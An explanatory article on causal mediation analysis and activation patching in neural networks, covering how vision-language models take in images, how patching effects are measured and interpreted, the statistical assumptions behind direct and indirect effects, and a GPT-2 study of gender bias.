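# Causal mediation analysis of neural networks and its limits for vision-language models

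## Vision-language models and activation patching

Causal mediation analysis is a set of methods for finding out how a cause brings about its effect. If a drug prevents strokes, a researcher may want to know how much of the benefit comes through lower blood pressure. Blood pressure is a mediator, something that the cause changes and that in turn changes the outcome. In a neural network, the cause is the input, the outcome is the answer, and any intermediate result the network computes could be a mediator. Networks are easier to study than patients in one respect, because a researcher can record an intermediate result exactly and set it to any value.

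*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys causal mediation analyses of neural networks and sorts them by the kind of mediator, from a whole layer down to a single neuron. The usual tool is activation patching, which copies an internal state from a model's run on one input into its run on another and measures how the output changes. Much of the early work used language models that take in only text. Vision-language models also take in an image and answer questions about it in words. Patching them raises difficulties that patching text-only models did not, and many of these come from how the image enters the model.

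### Inside a transformer

Both kinds of model are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (28 to 48 in the vision-language models below). Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The attention block contains several parallel heads. At each token position, a head computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, then uses those weights to combine information from their vectors. The MLP processes each position separately, so information can move between positions only through attention heads.

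Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the arrangement as a residual stream. Each block takes the vector at a position as input and adds its output to that vector instead of overwriting it. The state after ten layers is therefore the original token vector plus everything those layers have added. A layer's output stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, whether or not anything still uses it.

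After the last layer, the model converts the final state at each position into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The scores at the last position of the prompt determine how the answer begins. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position can draw on the entire input. For this reason, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) treats it as the natural place to look for a computation that depends on the whole input. Information from an image must reach this position by the last layer to affect how the answer begins.

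### How a picture gets in

A very common design turns the picture into extra tokens. A vision encoder, itself usually a transformer, cuts the picture into square patches and produces a vector for each. A connector then converts these vectors to the size the language model expects, and they go into the sequence alongside the words of the question. LLaVA-1.5, introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), is a simple case. Its encoder comes from CLIP, which was trained to produce similar vectors for a picture and its matching caption, and its connector is a two-layer MLP. The encoder takes pictures of 336 by 336 pixels and divides each into a grid of 24 by 24 patches (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026), so one picture occupies 576 positions, while a short question may take ten or twenty. Its successor, LLaVA-NeXT, encodes up to five such groups for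 one picture, or 2,880 tokens.

Other models merge neighbouring patches to reduce the number of image tokens. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists the token counts for seven models, with one view of each picture. InternVL3.5 merges 1,024 patches into 256 tokens. In Qwen2-VL, the number of tokens varies with the picture's size.

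Image tokens have no counterpart in the vocabulary. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes them as soft prompts, vectors that steer the language model. A researcher can swap "Paris" for "Rome" in a text prompt and leave everything else unchanged, but image tokens can't be swapped this way. The researcher has to alter either the pixels or the vectors, and this choice affects the results.

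The second route, cross-attention, keeps the image vectors separate from the text sequence and lets text positions read from them. BLIP, an older model and an early subject of patching, works this way, as does Llama-3.2-Vision. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) studies Llama-3.2-Vision alongside two models that use image tokens. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's engineers placed a cross-attention layer after every fourth ordinary layer. The 11-billion-parameter version therefore has 8 cross-attention layers out of 40, the figure given in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026).

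The third route uses no encoder. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model, the only one in its family without an encoder, that cuts the picture into squares of 48 by 48 pixels. Each square consists of 6,912 numbers, three colour values per pixel. One matrix multiplication with 35 million parameters turns the square into an image token. The larger Gemma 4 models use a 550-million-parameter encoder for this. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) counts this model and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling as the first large encoder-free models with public weights to handle text, sound and pictures together. Presumably the first layers of the language model do some of the encoder's work. Bhutani and colleagues see signs of this in Gemma but do not regard it as established.

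The table combines counts from Bhutani and colleagues with the Llama figures from Liu and colleagues.

| Model | How the picture enters | Positions per picture | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | encoder and connector | 576 | 32 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | encoder and merging connector | 256 | 36 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | encoder and merging connector | 132 (median) | 28 |
| Mistral Small 3.1-24B | encoder and merging connector | 81 | 40 |
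| Gemma 4 12B | direct projection | 280 | 48 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | cross-attention | none in the text sequence | 40 |

These differences determine which states a researcher can patch. In LLaVA, every layer updates the states of the image tokens, so the states copied after layer 5 will differ from those copied after layer 20. In Llama-3.2-Vision, the language layers hold no image positions and never update the image vectors, so the researcher has to patch the output of a cross-attention layer or the text states. Gemma 4 12B has no encoder stage to patch. Liu and colleagues had to write separate patching code for each family of models before they could compare them.

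*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* also covers causal tracing, a form of activation patching, in text-to-image models, which generate images from written prompts.

### One patching experiment

Bhutani and colleagues illustrate their method with a photograph and a question whose correct answer is "two". The model outputs "two" for the clean photograph but "one" for a degraded copy.

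1. Run the model on the clean photograph and save the states of the image tokens after each layer of interest. This is the clean run.
2. Run it on the degraded photograph with the same question and the same answer options, and record the wrong answer. This is the corrupted run. Both photographs must yield the same number of tokens, or the states will not line up.
3. Run the degraded photograph again, but after one chosen layer overwrite the image-token states with the saved clean ones. The remaining layers run as usual on this mixture of clean image states and degraded text states.
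4. Compare the answer with those of the first two runs.
5. Repeat at other layers, or with fewer tokens.

In the example, the answer returns to "two" if the patch is applied at an early enough layer. At a later layer, the same patch changes nothing. A natural explanation is that the information needed for the answer has already passed from the degraded picture to the text positions. A programming error could also make a patch ineffective, so Bhutani and colleagues checked that setting the states to zero at each location changed at least one answer, and that restoring every clean state at the first location reproduced the clean answer.

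Copying a clean state into the corrupted run is called restoring. Removing is the reverse, copying a corrupted state into the clean run to see whether the model still gives the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two are not symmetric. Restoring tests whether a state is enough to bring the behaviour back, while removing tests whether the behaviour depends on it, and the formal theory defines a separate effect for each.

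They also point out that patching can only find parts of a model that process the difference between the two inputs. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that handle the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds the parts that handle language, and may miss those that recall the fact. The same reasoning favours narrow changes to pictures. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, erase one object from a picture of two, which changes little besides that object and the count. Blurring changes nearly every image patch, so if patching then restores the original answer, the result shows less about which visual information mattered.

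### Measuring the result

Suppose the three runs give these logits, invented here for the arithmetic.

| Run | "two" | "one" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14.0 | 11.0 | +3 |
| Corrupted | 11.5 | 12.5 | −1 |
| Patched | 12.8 | 11.8 | +1 |

The logit difference is the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one. To compare patches across questions, researchers usually rescale it by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

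recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.5

A recovery of 1 means that the patch restored the whole gap, and 0 means that it had no effect. The score can exceed 1 if the patch overshoots, or fall below 0 if it pushes the model further towards the wrong answer. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) uses this score without clipping it, and computes it from the log-probability of the complete answer because a number read off a chart may span several tokens. The ratio becomes erratic when the clean and corrupted runs nearly agree. The chart study reports no gap smaller than a millionth, which rules out division by zero but still allows gaps small enough to make the score unreliable.

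Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than the alternatives, largely because each layer adds to the residual stream and so adds, roughly, to the logits. Probabilities are not linear in the logits, so they can give a different recovery. If "two" and "one" shared all the probability in the example, the right answer would have a probability of 0.95 in the clean run, 0.27 in the corrupted run and 0.73 in the patched run, and the recovery would be 0.68 instead of 0.5. The choice of metric can also change where an effect appears to be located. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the last token of the subject in a factual prompt appeared more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

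The logit difference can also mislead. If a patch damages the model until "two" and "one" have equal logits, the difference moves from −1 to 0, which counts as a recovery of 0.25 even though the patch has restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the separate logits as well.

A flip rate is easier to understand. It is the share of examples in which the patch changes the answer to a specified alternative, here from "one" to "two". The patch in the table counts as a flip even though it recovered only half the gap. Because an answer either flips or does not, the measure can hide partial effects. For example, a patch that adds 0.8 to the logit difference flips every example that starts at −0.5 but none that starts at −1. For similar reasons, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) prefers a measure based on logit difference and reports the share of flipped predictions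 beside it.

Flip rates also depend heavily on the denominator. Bhutani and colleagues restored only the 16 image tokens they ranked highest and repaired 24 to 47 per cent of the recoverable cases, meaning those the model got right on the clean picture and wrong on the degraded one. The same repairs made up 4 to 8 per cent of all cases. Flip rates depend just as much on how much of the sequence the patch covers. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), replacing the states at all positions flipped 60 to 84 per cent of answers across nine models, while replacing only those at text positions flipped at most 2 per cent.

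### What a state contains and what the model uses

Patching is laborious, and there are quicker ways to look inside a model. One is to train a simple classifier, or probe, to predict something, such as the number of objects in the picture, from an internal state. Another is the logit lens, which converts a state from an earlier layer to logits in the same way the model converts the state from its last layer. Both methods show what information can be extracted from a state, but not whether the model uses it.

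The architecture alone shows that a probe can find information in a state that the model doesn't use. After the last layer, no attention heads remain to move information between positions, and the next token depends only on the last position. Changing the image-token states there therefore cannot change the next token, even if those states describe the image perfectly. The same can be true to a lesser degree in earlier layers, because information stays in the residual stream after later layers have stopped using it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a further problem with probes. Many different probes can reach the same accuracy by picking up different directions in a state, so their accuracy doesn't show which direction, if any, the model uses.

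Huang and Chang tested whether a model uses the information that a probe can decode from it, using a small vision transformer they had trained to count black shapes on a grid. In the final layers, a probe could decode the total count from the tokens of individual objects with over 90 per cent accuracy, yet patching those tokens did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on the object tokens, but copying one object's token from a two-object picture into a run on a one-object picture changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though that object was in both pictures. They confirmed the pattern on 20 pairs of pictures. This is one model on a toy task, but a single clear case is enough to show that decodable information is not necessarily used.

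The gap also appears in full-sized models. At the deepest layers that Bhutani and colleagues tested in five vision-language models, restoring the image tokens repaired at most 1.2 per cent of the recoverable answers. Yet probes on the average image-token state at that depth kept 79 to 89 per cent of their clean-picture accuracy when the pictures were degraded. (These ratios do not show the probes' absolute accuracy.) *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports the opposite mismatch, from a search for the direction in Qwen3-VL-8B's states with the strongest causal effect on two text tasks. That direction told the tasks apart with an accuracy of only 0.54, compared with an average of 0.83 for random directions and 1.00 for a probe on the full state, so a search based on decodability would have missed it.

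A null result from patching needs as much scrutiny as a positive result from probing. In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) studied wrong answers on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. In 68 to 91 per cent of the errors, depending on the model, the logit lens ranked the right answer first somewhere in the middle layers. Patching whole-layer states there flipped no answers in two models and at most 1 in 50 at any one location in the third. Zhang concludes that the model encodes the right answer without using it.

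The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks, though it may still be true. The lens criterion is lenient, since the right answer had to rank first at only one of 12 to 21 layers, on questions with two possible answers. Zhang also patched only one position at a time. The replacement states came from examples with the opposite correct answer, but a flip counted only if the patched model switched to the right answer for the original picture. For example, if the truth is "yes" and the model wrongly says "no", the replacement comes from a run that correctly said "no". There is little reason to expect that patch to produce a "yes", even if the middle layers do control the answer.

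## Direct and indirect effects, and the assumptions behind them

Restoring a state and removing it measure two different indirect effects. Both definitions come from epidemiology, where researchers asked how much of an exposure's effect on disease passes through an intermediate variable. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) worked out when a trial can separate this part of the effect from the rest. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) then related the definitions to paths through a causal graph, in a way that also works for nonlinear systems.

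One of Pearl's examples shows why it is useful to separate direct and indirect effects. A contraceptive pill may cause blood clots directly, but it also reduces the risk of clots indirectly by preventing pregnancies, which can cause them too. Because these effects have opposite signs, a study of the total effect could find almost nothing even if the pill itself were harmful. The total effect would also vary between groups of women, depending on how many would otherwise have become pregnant.

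### Five effects and an interaction

Let x be the input, with x = 1 for the clean input and x = 0 for the corrupted one, like treatment and no treatment in a drug trial. Y(x, m) is the model's output when it receives input x and the mediator has state m, where m = 1 is the mediator's state in the clean run and m = 0 is its state in the corrupted run. The two values of x and two values of m give four possible runs.

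| | Mediator in its corrupted state | Mediator in its clean state |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted input | Y(0,0), the corrupted run | Y(0,1), restoring |
| Clean input | Y(1,0), removing | Y(1,1), the clean run |

The effects are differences between these runs:

- Total effect: Y(1,1) − Y(0,0).
- Controlled direct effect: Y(1,m) − Y(0,m), where the researcher picks one value of m and uses it in every case.
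- Pure direct effect: Y(1,0) − Y(0,0). The input changes, but the mediator stays as it was in the corrupted run.
- Pure indirect effect: Y(0,1) − Y(0,0). Only the mediator changes, and everything else stays corrupted.
- Total indirect effect: Y(1,1) − Y(1,0). This is the output lost when only the mediator takes its corrupted state.
- Interaction: the total indirect effect minus the pure indirect effect, or Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0).

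A study of many people or many prompts averages each difference over all of them.

The pure direct effect can be zero when the controlled direct effect is not. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and whose treatment works only in combination with aspirin. The pure direct effect of the treatment is zero because it is defined with aspirin at its untreated level, which is none. The controlled direct effect is also zero if the researcher fixes aspirin at none, but not at a full dose.

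A researcher can block the indirect route by fixing the aspirin dose, but has no variable to fix that would block the direct route, so there is no controlled indirect effect. Pearl's solution was to withhold the treatment and give the patient as much aspirin as they would have taken under treatment. The resulting outcome is Y(0,1). Restoring a clean state in a corrupted run is the same operation.

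Researchers use "natural indirect effect" for both the pure and the total indirect effect. Pearl means the pure one. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, mean the total one, as do Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. In their survey, Mueller and colleagues also give a formula for the total one, but call it just an "indirect effect". Before comparing two results, a reader has to check whether the researchers restored or removed the mediator's effect.

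### How the effects add up

To split the total effect, add and subtract Y(1,0):

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)]

The first bracket is the pure direct effect and the second is the total indirect effect. By the definition of the interaction, the total indirect effect equals the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. Therefore

total effect = pure direct effect + pure indirect effect + interaction.

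This is only arithmetic on four numbers, so it holds for any system. The same result in another form is

Y(x, m) = Y(0,0) + (pure direct) · x + (pure indirect) · m + (interaction) · x · m,

which gives the right output for all four runs. Two invented examples show how far the indirect effects can diverge.

| | Y(0,0) | Y(1,0) | Y(0,1) | Y(1,1) | Total | Pure direct | Pure indirect | Total indirect | Interaction |
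|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Redundancy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In the amplification example, the rest of the model strengthens the mediator's effect. Restoring the mediator recovers 1 of the 6 points between the corrupted and clean runs (17 per cent), while removing it loses 4 (67 per cent). A researcher who ran only one of these tests would judge the mediator to be either minor or the main route, depending on the test.

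In the redundancy example, the mediator and the rest of the model can each produce the answer alone, so restoring the mediator recovers the full effect and removing it changes nothing. The pure direct and pure indirect effects are each 100 per cent of the total, so they can't be read as shares of a whole. The interaction is −1 because adding the two effects counts the same effect twice.

The recovery score introduced earlier is the pure indirect effect divided by the total effect. In the worked example with "two" and "one", that was 2 points out of 4. The remaining 2 points are the pure direct effect plus the interaction. Separating those two requires one more run, a clean run with the corrupted state patched in.

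Interaction arises because the layers after the mediator are not linear. An attention head adds its output to the residual stream, and later layers receive only the sum. Let a be the change in the head's output between the two inputs and b the change in everything else in the stream. Suppose the stream were a single number z and the later layers simply squared it. The interaction would be

(z + a + b)² − (z + a)² − (z + b)² + z² = 2ab.

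Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the general version, in which a and b are vectors. If the output measure is smooth, as a logit difference is, the interaction is aᵀHb, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction is therefore zero if the output is linear over that region, and small if the two inputs barely differ in their effect on either the mediator or the rest of the stream. Choosing a closely matched pair of inputs makes restoring and removing agree more, but the mediator and the rest of the model may still interact on a different pair. In GPT-2, the measured interactions, covered later, are sometimes large enough to change the ranking of attention heads by importance.

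### Why studies of people need more assumptions

A randomised trial gives the average of Y(1,1) directly from the treated group and the average of Y(0,0) from the untreated group. The mixed outcomes are much harder to measure. To measure Y(0,1), a researcher would have to withhold the drug and give each patient the amount of aspirin that patient would have taken on the drug. Learning that amount requires treating the patient, who, as Pearl points out, can then no longer serve in the untreated group.

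Randomising the aspirin as well does not solve the problem. Suppose a drug cures everyone who takes it, and half of those treated also take aspirin because the drug gives them headaches. Untreated patients take no aspirin and none of them recover, but when a trial gives them aspirin, half recover. The pure indirect effect is the recovery rate if nobody took the drug and patients took aspirin only if the drug would have led them to. This rate is 0.5 if aspirin cures the same patients who would take it, 0 if it cures the other half, and 0.25 if the two traits are unrelated. The trial data look the same in all three cases.

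Robins and Greenland showed that this difficulty is general. Even a trial that randomises both the exposure and the intermediate variable can separate the direct from the indirect effect only when the two never interact to cause disease.

Researchers who study people therefore add assumptions. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) lists four, each of which may hold only after adjustment for measured background variables such as age:

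- No unmeasured variable affects both the exposure and the outcome.
- No unmeasured variable affects both the exposure and the mediator.
- No unmeasured variable affects both the mediator and the outcome.
- The outcome a person would have under one exposure, with the mediator set to a given value, is independent of the value the mediator would take under the other exposure. In symbols, Y(x, m) is independent of M(x′), where M(x′) is the mediator's value under exposure x′.

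Randomising the exposure rules out confounders of the exposure. Ruling out confounding between mediator and outcome requires either randomising the mediator or having good data on their common causes. The last assumption is called cross-world because it relates a person's outcome under one exposure to the same person's mediator under another. No physical experiment can ensure that it holds, so making this assumption in the aspirin example amounts to choosing 0.25 without evidence.

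Andrews and Didelez show that the cross-world assumption can fail even when every ordinary confounding assumption holds. In their example, the treatment is knee surgery, the mediator is walking speed and the outcome is quality of life. A hypothetical gene slows walking in people who keep their natural knee, but not in people with an artificial one. After surgery, the same gene worsens scarring, which lowers quality of life. Because the gene affects only walking speed in patients without surgery, and affects quality of life only through scarring in patients with it, it confounds nothing within either group. But it still links M(0), a patient's walking speed without surgery, to Y(1, m), the same patient's quality of life with surgery.

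They also simulated how much this could matter in medically plausible settings with a yes-or-no outcome. The standard formula missed the true pure direct effect by at most about 0.04, though that was a relative error of almost 70 per cent. Without the cross-world assumption, the data from that case were compatible with any pure direct effect from −0.42 to 0.57.

Some statisticians have tried to avoid the assumption by changing the question. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops definitions that future randomised trials could test without any cross-world quantities. One version of this idea splits the exposure into two components, one that acts through the mediator and one that does not. The older approach remains in use all the same. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Network Data with Graph Neural Network*, still need a cross-world condition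 to estimate how much of the effect of an insurance training session in rural China passed through farmers' knowledge of insurance. (The network in their title is a social one, and the neural network is a tool for estimation, not the thing under study.)

### What a network makes easier

Checking the cross-world assumption would require what Andrews and Didelez, following Robins and Greenland, call a "crossover trial without carryover effects". The researcher observes a person under the exposure, returns everything to its earlier condition and then observes the same person without the exposure. This is rarely possible with people but routine with a neural network, because the weights stay the same and nothing from one run remains in the next. The researcher can also set the network's mediator, which a crossover trial of the exposure alone does not allow, and can therefore compute Y(0,1) for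 each prompt.

*Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) includes one more condition, consistency. If a person's mediator would take the value m under treatment, then setting it to m must have the same result as letting it take that value. This can fail in people, because lowering blood pressure by exercise may not have the same consequences as lowering it to the same level by medication. In a network, anything computed from two identical state vectors will be the same.

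| Assumption | In people | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| No confounding of the exposure | Randomising the exposure ensures it | The researcher chooses the input |
| No confounding between mediator and outcome | Needs a randomised mediator or data on common causes | The researcher sets the state |
| Cross-world independence | No experiment can ensure it | Unnecessary, because the researcher can compute the mixed outcome for each input |
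| Consistency | Depends on how the mediator reached its value | Holds for exact states |

Because of this advantage, much of the concern about identification in the medical literature (whether the available data and assumptions fix a single value for the effect) does not transfer. However, the advantage applies only when the mediator is the exact vector. If the researcher describes the mediator as "the number of objects in the picture", consistency becomes doubtful again, because many different vectors could represent "two" and they need not all have the same effect.

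### The recanting witness

The effects defined so far divide all routes into those that pass through the mediator and those that do not. Pearl also defined path-specific effects, which are transmitted along any chosen set of routes. Every connection on a chosen route carries the value it would have under the changed input, and every other connection keeps its original value.

Some of these effects can't be identified from experiments on people. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) illustrates this with a simplified model of treatment with AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS. In the model, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, while headaches affect it only through painkillers.

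Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics as though they had never received AZT. The answer requires two values of pneumonia for each patient: the level with AZT, to calculate its direct effect on survival, and the level without AZT, to calculate its effect on antibiotic use. No trial observes both in one patient. The researcher can answer the same question about painkillers because headaches affect survival only through painkiller use, so the calculation never requires two values of the same variable.

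More generally, suppose the exposure affects a variable W along a route the researcher wants to keep. If the researcher also wants to keep one route from W to the outcome and block another, the effect is not identifiable. Avin and his co-authors prove that this is the only obstacle to identification when no hidden variables create spurious correlations. Such a W is called a recanting witness, because it is like a witness who gives one account of the exposure on one route and the opposite account on another. Measuring W does not help. Andrews and Didelez explain that a person's values of W with and without the exposure are usually correlated, because both depend on the same hidden traits, but researchers never observe the two values together.

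A transformer has a recanting witness at every layer. For example, the residual stream entering layer 20 provides the input to an attention head in that layer and also continues past the head to later layers. Any change in the model's input that reaches the head therefore also reaches the path around it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that this is true of every head and every MLP, because each adds its output to the stream instead of replacing it.

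In a neural network, a recanting witness does not prevent researchers from measuring a path-specific effect, because they can save the residual stream from both the clean and corrupted runs and use each version where it is needed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that restoring an attention head gives exactly the path-specific effect through that head, with every connection that bypasses it held at its corrupted value. Removing the head gives this effect plus the interaction between the head and the connections that bypass it.

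Either number may combine the effects of several paths. The head's clean state reflects every route by which the input influenced it. The head's output can then pass through each later block or bypass it through the residual stream. If 12 layers follow, each with an attention block and an MLP, there are 24 blocks and 2²⁴ routes, or about 17 million, without counting separate heads or token positions. Patching measures the combined effect of all these routes. Path patching, discussed with the GPT-2 circuit, narrows the measurement to chosen connections.

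When Bhutani and colleagues restored the image tokens after a late layer, the text positions were the bypass, and they stayed corrupted. A pure indirect effect of zero at that layer means that clean image tokens are not enough to change the answer while the text positions are corrupted. The image tokens may still have contributed at earlier layers.

### What rerunning the model cannot settle

Researchers can rerun a network and set its states, so they do not need the assumptions about confounding. They still need assumptions about how to interpret the measured effects. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) list three for activation patching: the components the researcher picked out account for all the causal pathways, the patch activates no dormant circuit, and the metric reflects the property of interest. The first applies when a researcher claims to have found a complete circuit. For an individual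 mediator, five conditions seem most important.

The mediator has to be a meaningful unit. A layer's state contains many kinds of information, and patching the whole vector moves all of it. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model whose refusal of a request might pass through a representation of toxicity, or of something that often accompanies toxicity, such as the mention of a demographic group. Patching the entire layer could show the same large effect in both cases, but the two models would behave differently on a harmless request that mentions the group. Smaller units do not necessarily solve this, since the information may lie along a direction that involves many neurons.

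The patched states should also be ones that the model could reach on some input. Researchers sometimes replace a state with zeros or with its average over many prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that no input produces the averaged state used in one well-known study of GPT-2, so the pure indirect effect and the interaction are undefined in that case. Copying a state from a real run is better, but Y(0,1) still combines a clean mediator with corrupted surroundings, and there may be no input that produces this combination. The later layers were not trained on such mixtures, so the change in output may partly reflect their response to unfamiliar states.

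What a patch measures also depends on the contrast between the inputs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 on a task in which it has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. When the corrupted prompts used unrelated names, one attention head ranked second of 144 by total indirect effect. When the corrupted prompts only swapped the two names, the same head fell outside the top 26. The head responds to the repetition of a name, which swapping the names preserves, so both rankings are correct for their own contrasts.

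Patching can also activate a route that the model does not normally use. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, (u, v). The clean state is (1, 0) and the corrupted state is (0, 0). Later layers do not use u. They would respond to v, but it is zero in both runs. Copying the whole clean state therefore leaves the output unchanged, as it should. Now suppose the researcher patches only the direction halfway between u and v. The clean state has a component of 1/√2 along this direction and the corrupted state has none, so the patch moves the corrupted state to (0.5, 0.5). The output changes because v is now non-zero, even though v was the same in both original runs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* demonstrated this kind of illusion in real language models. The illusion is especially a risk when patching directions within a state, and comparing the result with a patch of the whole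 state is a useful check.

Finally, the size and even the existence of an interaction depend on the outcome measure. In the earlier example, with logit differences of −1, +1 and +3, if removing the mediator also gives +1, the pure and total indirect effects are both 2 and the interaction is zero. Measured by the matching probabilities (0.27 in the corrupted run, 0.73 in both patched runs and 0.95 in the clean run), the pure indirect effect is 0.46, the total indirect effect is 0.22 and the interaction is −0.24. The mediator now looks partly redundant, although the model hasn't changed. This is another reason to prefer logit differences, but a researcher who cares how often the model answers correctly may still need a different measure.

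### Do researchers state their assumptions?

Lin and Liu argue that researchers who make causal claims about networks should state the assumptions behind those claims, as economists generally do. They looked for a dedicated section on identification assumptions in 30 interpretability papers and found none.

The figure is limited evidence because the two people who coded the 30 papers worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract rarely shows whether the main text contains such a section. They agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions only 57 per cent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An earlier audit of ten papers is better evidence because it used the main texts. It also found no dedicated section, though six of the ten papers discussed their assumptions in part. However,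 only one person coded those papers, and Lin and Liu chose them deliberately instead of sampling them.

The audits also covered the subtler mistake of treating a good score on a validation test as if it established the causal claim. Lin and Liu counted 19 or 26 cases in the set of 30, depending on how they settled disagreements. The mistake was less common in work on activation patching, where 2 of 7 papers made it under the stricter rule. Lin and Liu suggest that earlier work on patching illusions had made researchers in that area more careful.

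A paper can satisfy an assumption without stating it, and the classic confounding assumptions hardly need a section when the researcher controls every state. Researchers have more reason to disclose their choice of mediator, contrast and outcome measure, since the same model can give opposite results under different choices. Lin and Liu propose that researchers number their assumptions, test at least one or say what evidence would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. They acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate.

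## Gender bias in language models and in vision-language models

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) introduced causal mediation analysis to language models in order to study gender bias. It examined which parts of GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, lead the model to associate nurses with women. Earlier studies had either measured bias in a model's output or looked for gender information inside the model, without connecting the two.

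### Nurses, farmers and pronouns

In the neuron experiments, Vig and colleagues put 169 professions into 17 templates to make prompts such as "The nurse said that". They divided the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the one that fits it. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and the natural logarithm of the ratio is the logit difference between the two pronouns. They then replaced each profession with a word for the gender opposite to its stereotype, so "nurse" became "man" and "doctor" became "woman". The total effect is the relative change in the ratio.

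| Prompt | "he" | "she" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

total effect = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

Stereotypes account for only part of the total effect. If GPT-2 had no preference after "nurse", the first ratio would be 1 and the total effect would still be 12.1, because "he" is the right pronoun for a man. A neuron that mediates the effect may therefore encode only that the subject is male. But stereotypes do contribute, since the logarithm of the total effect correlated at 0.35 to 0.45 with people's ratings of how gendered each profession is.

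To study the attention heads, they used sentences from two existing datasets, WinoBias and Winogender, in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits if "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" fits if "she" is the farmer. They changed the input by swapping "she" for "he", and treated each head's attention weights from the pronoun to the earlier words as the mediators.

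In both experiments they measured the pure indirect effect, with the original prompt as x = 0 and the altered one as x = 1.

### Where the effects were

In GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads in 12 layers, changing 10 heads had as large an effect on WinoBias as changing all 144. The first six of these 10 were in layers 4 and 5. Of the three heads with the largest effects, one attended to the stereotypical candidate for the pronoun, one to the words just after it, and one to the other candidate.

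The other 134 heads also have effects, but these cancel out. Vig and colleagues built the set by adding whichever head raised the combined effect most, and they found that many of the remaining heads reduced it.

Changing 4 per cent of the neurons was enough to match the full effect on the profession prompts, and 57 per cent of those neurons were in the word embeddings or the first layer. This concentration follows partly from the design. The interventions changed neurons only at the position of the profession, where replacing the entire embedding is the same as replacing the word, so the embeddings together must reproduce the whole effect, whatever the later layers do. Still, *What Changed?* (2022), which examined language models after debiasing, also found that the neurons whose behaviour had changed most were in the first two layers, including the embeddings.

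The concentration in a few heads also appeared in two other models that predict text from left to right, Transformer-XL and XLNet. In BERT and its relatives, which fill in missing words, the concentration depended on how the researchers scored the continuations.

Total effects varied with model size as follows.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | WinoBias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
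| GPT-2 small, random weights | 117 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 distil | 82 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 131 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 116 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 97 |
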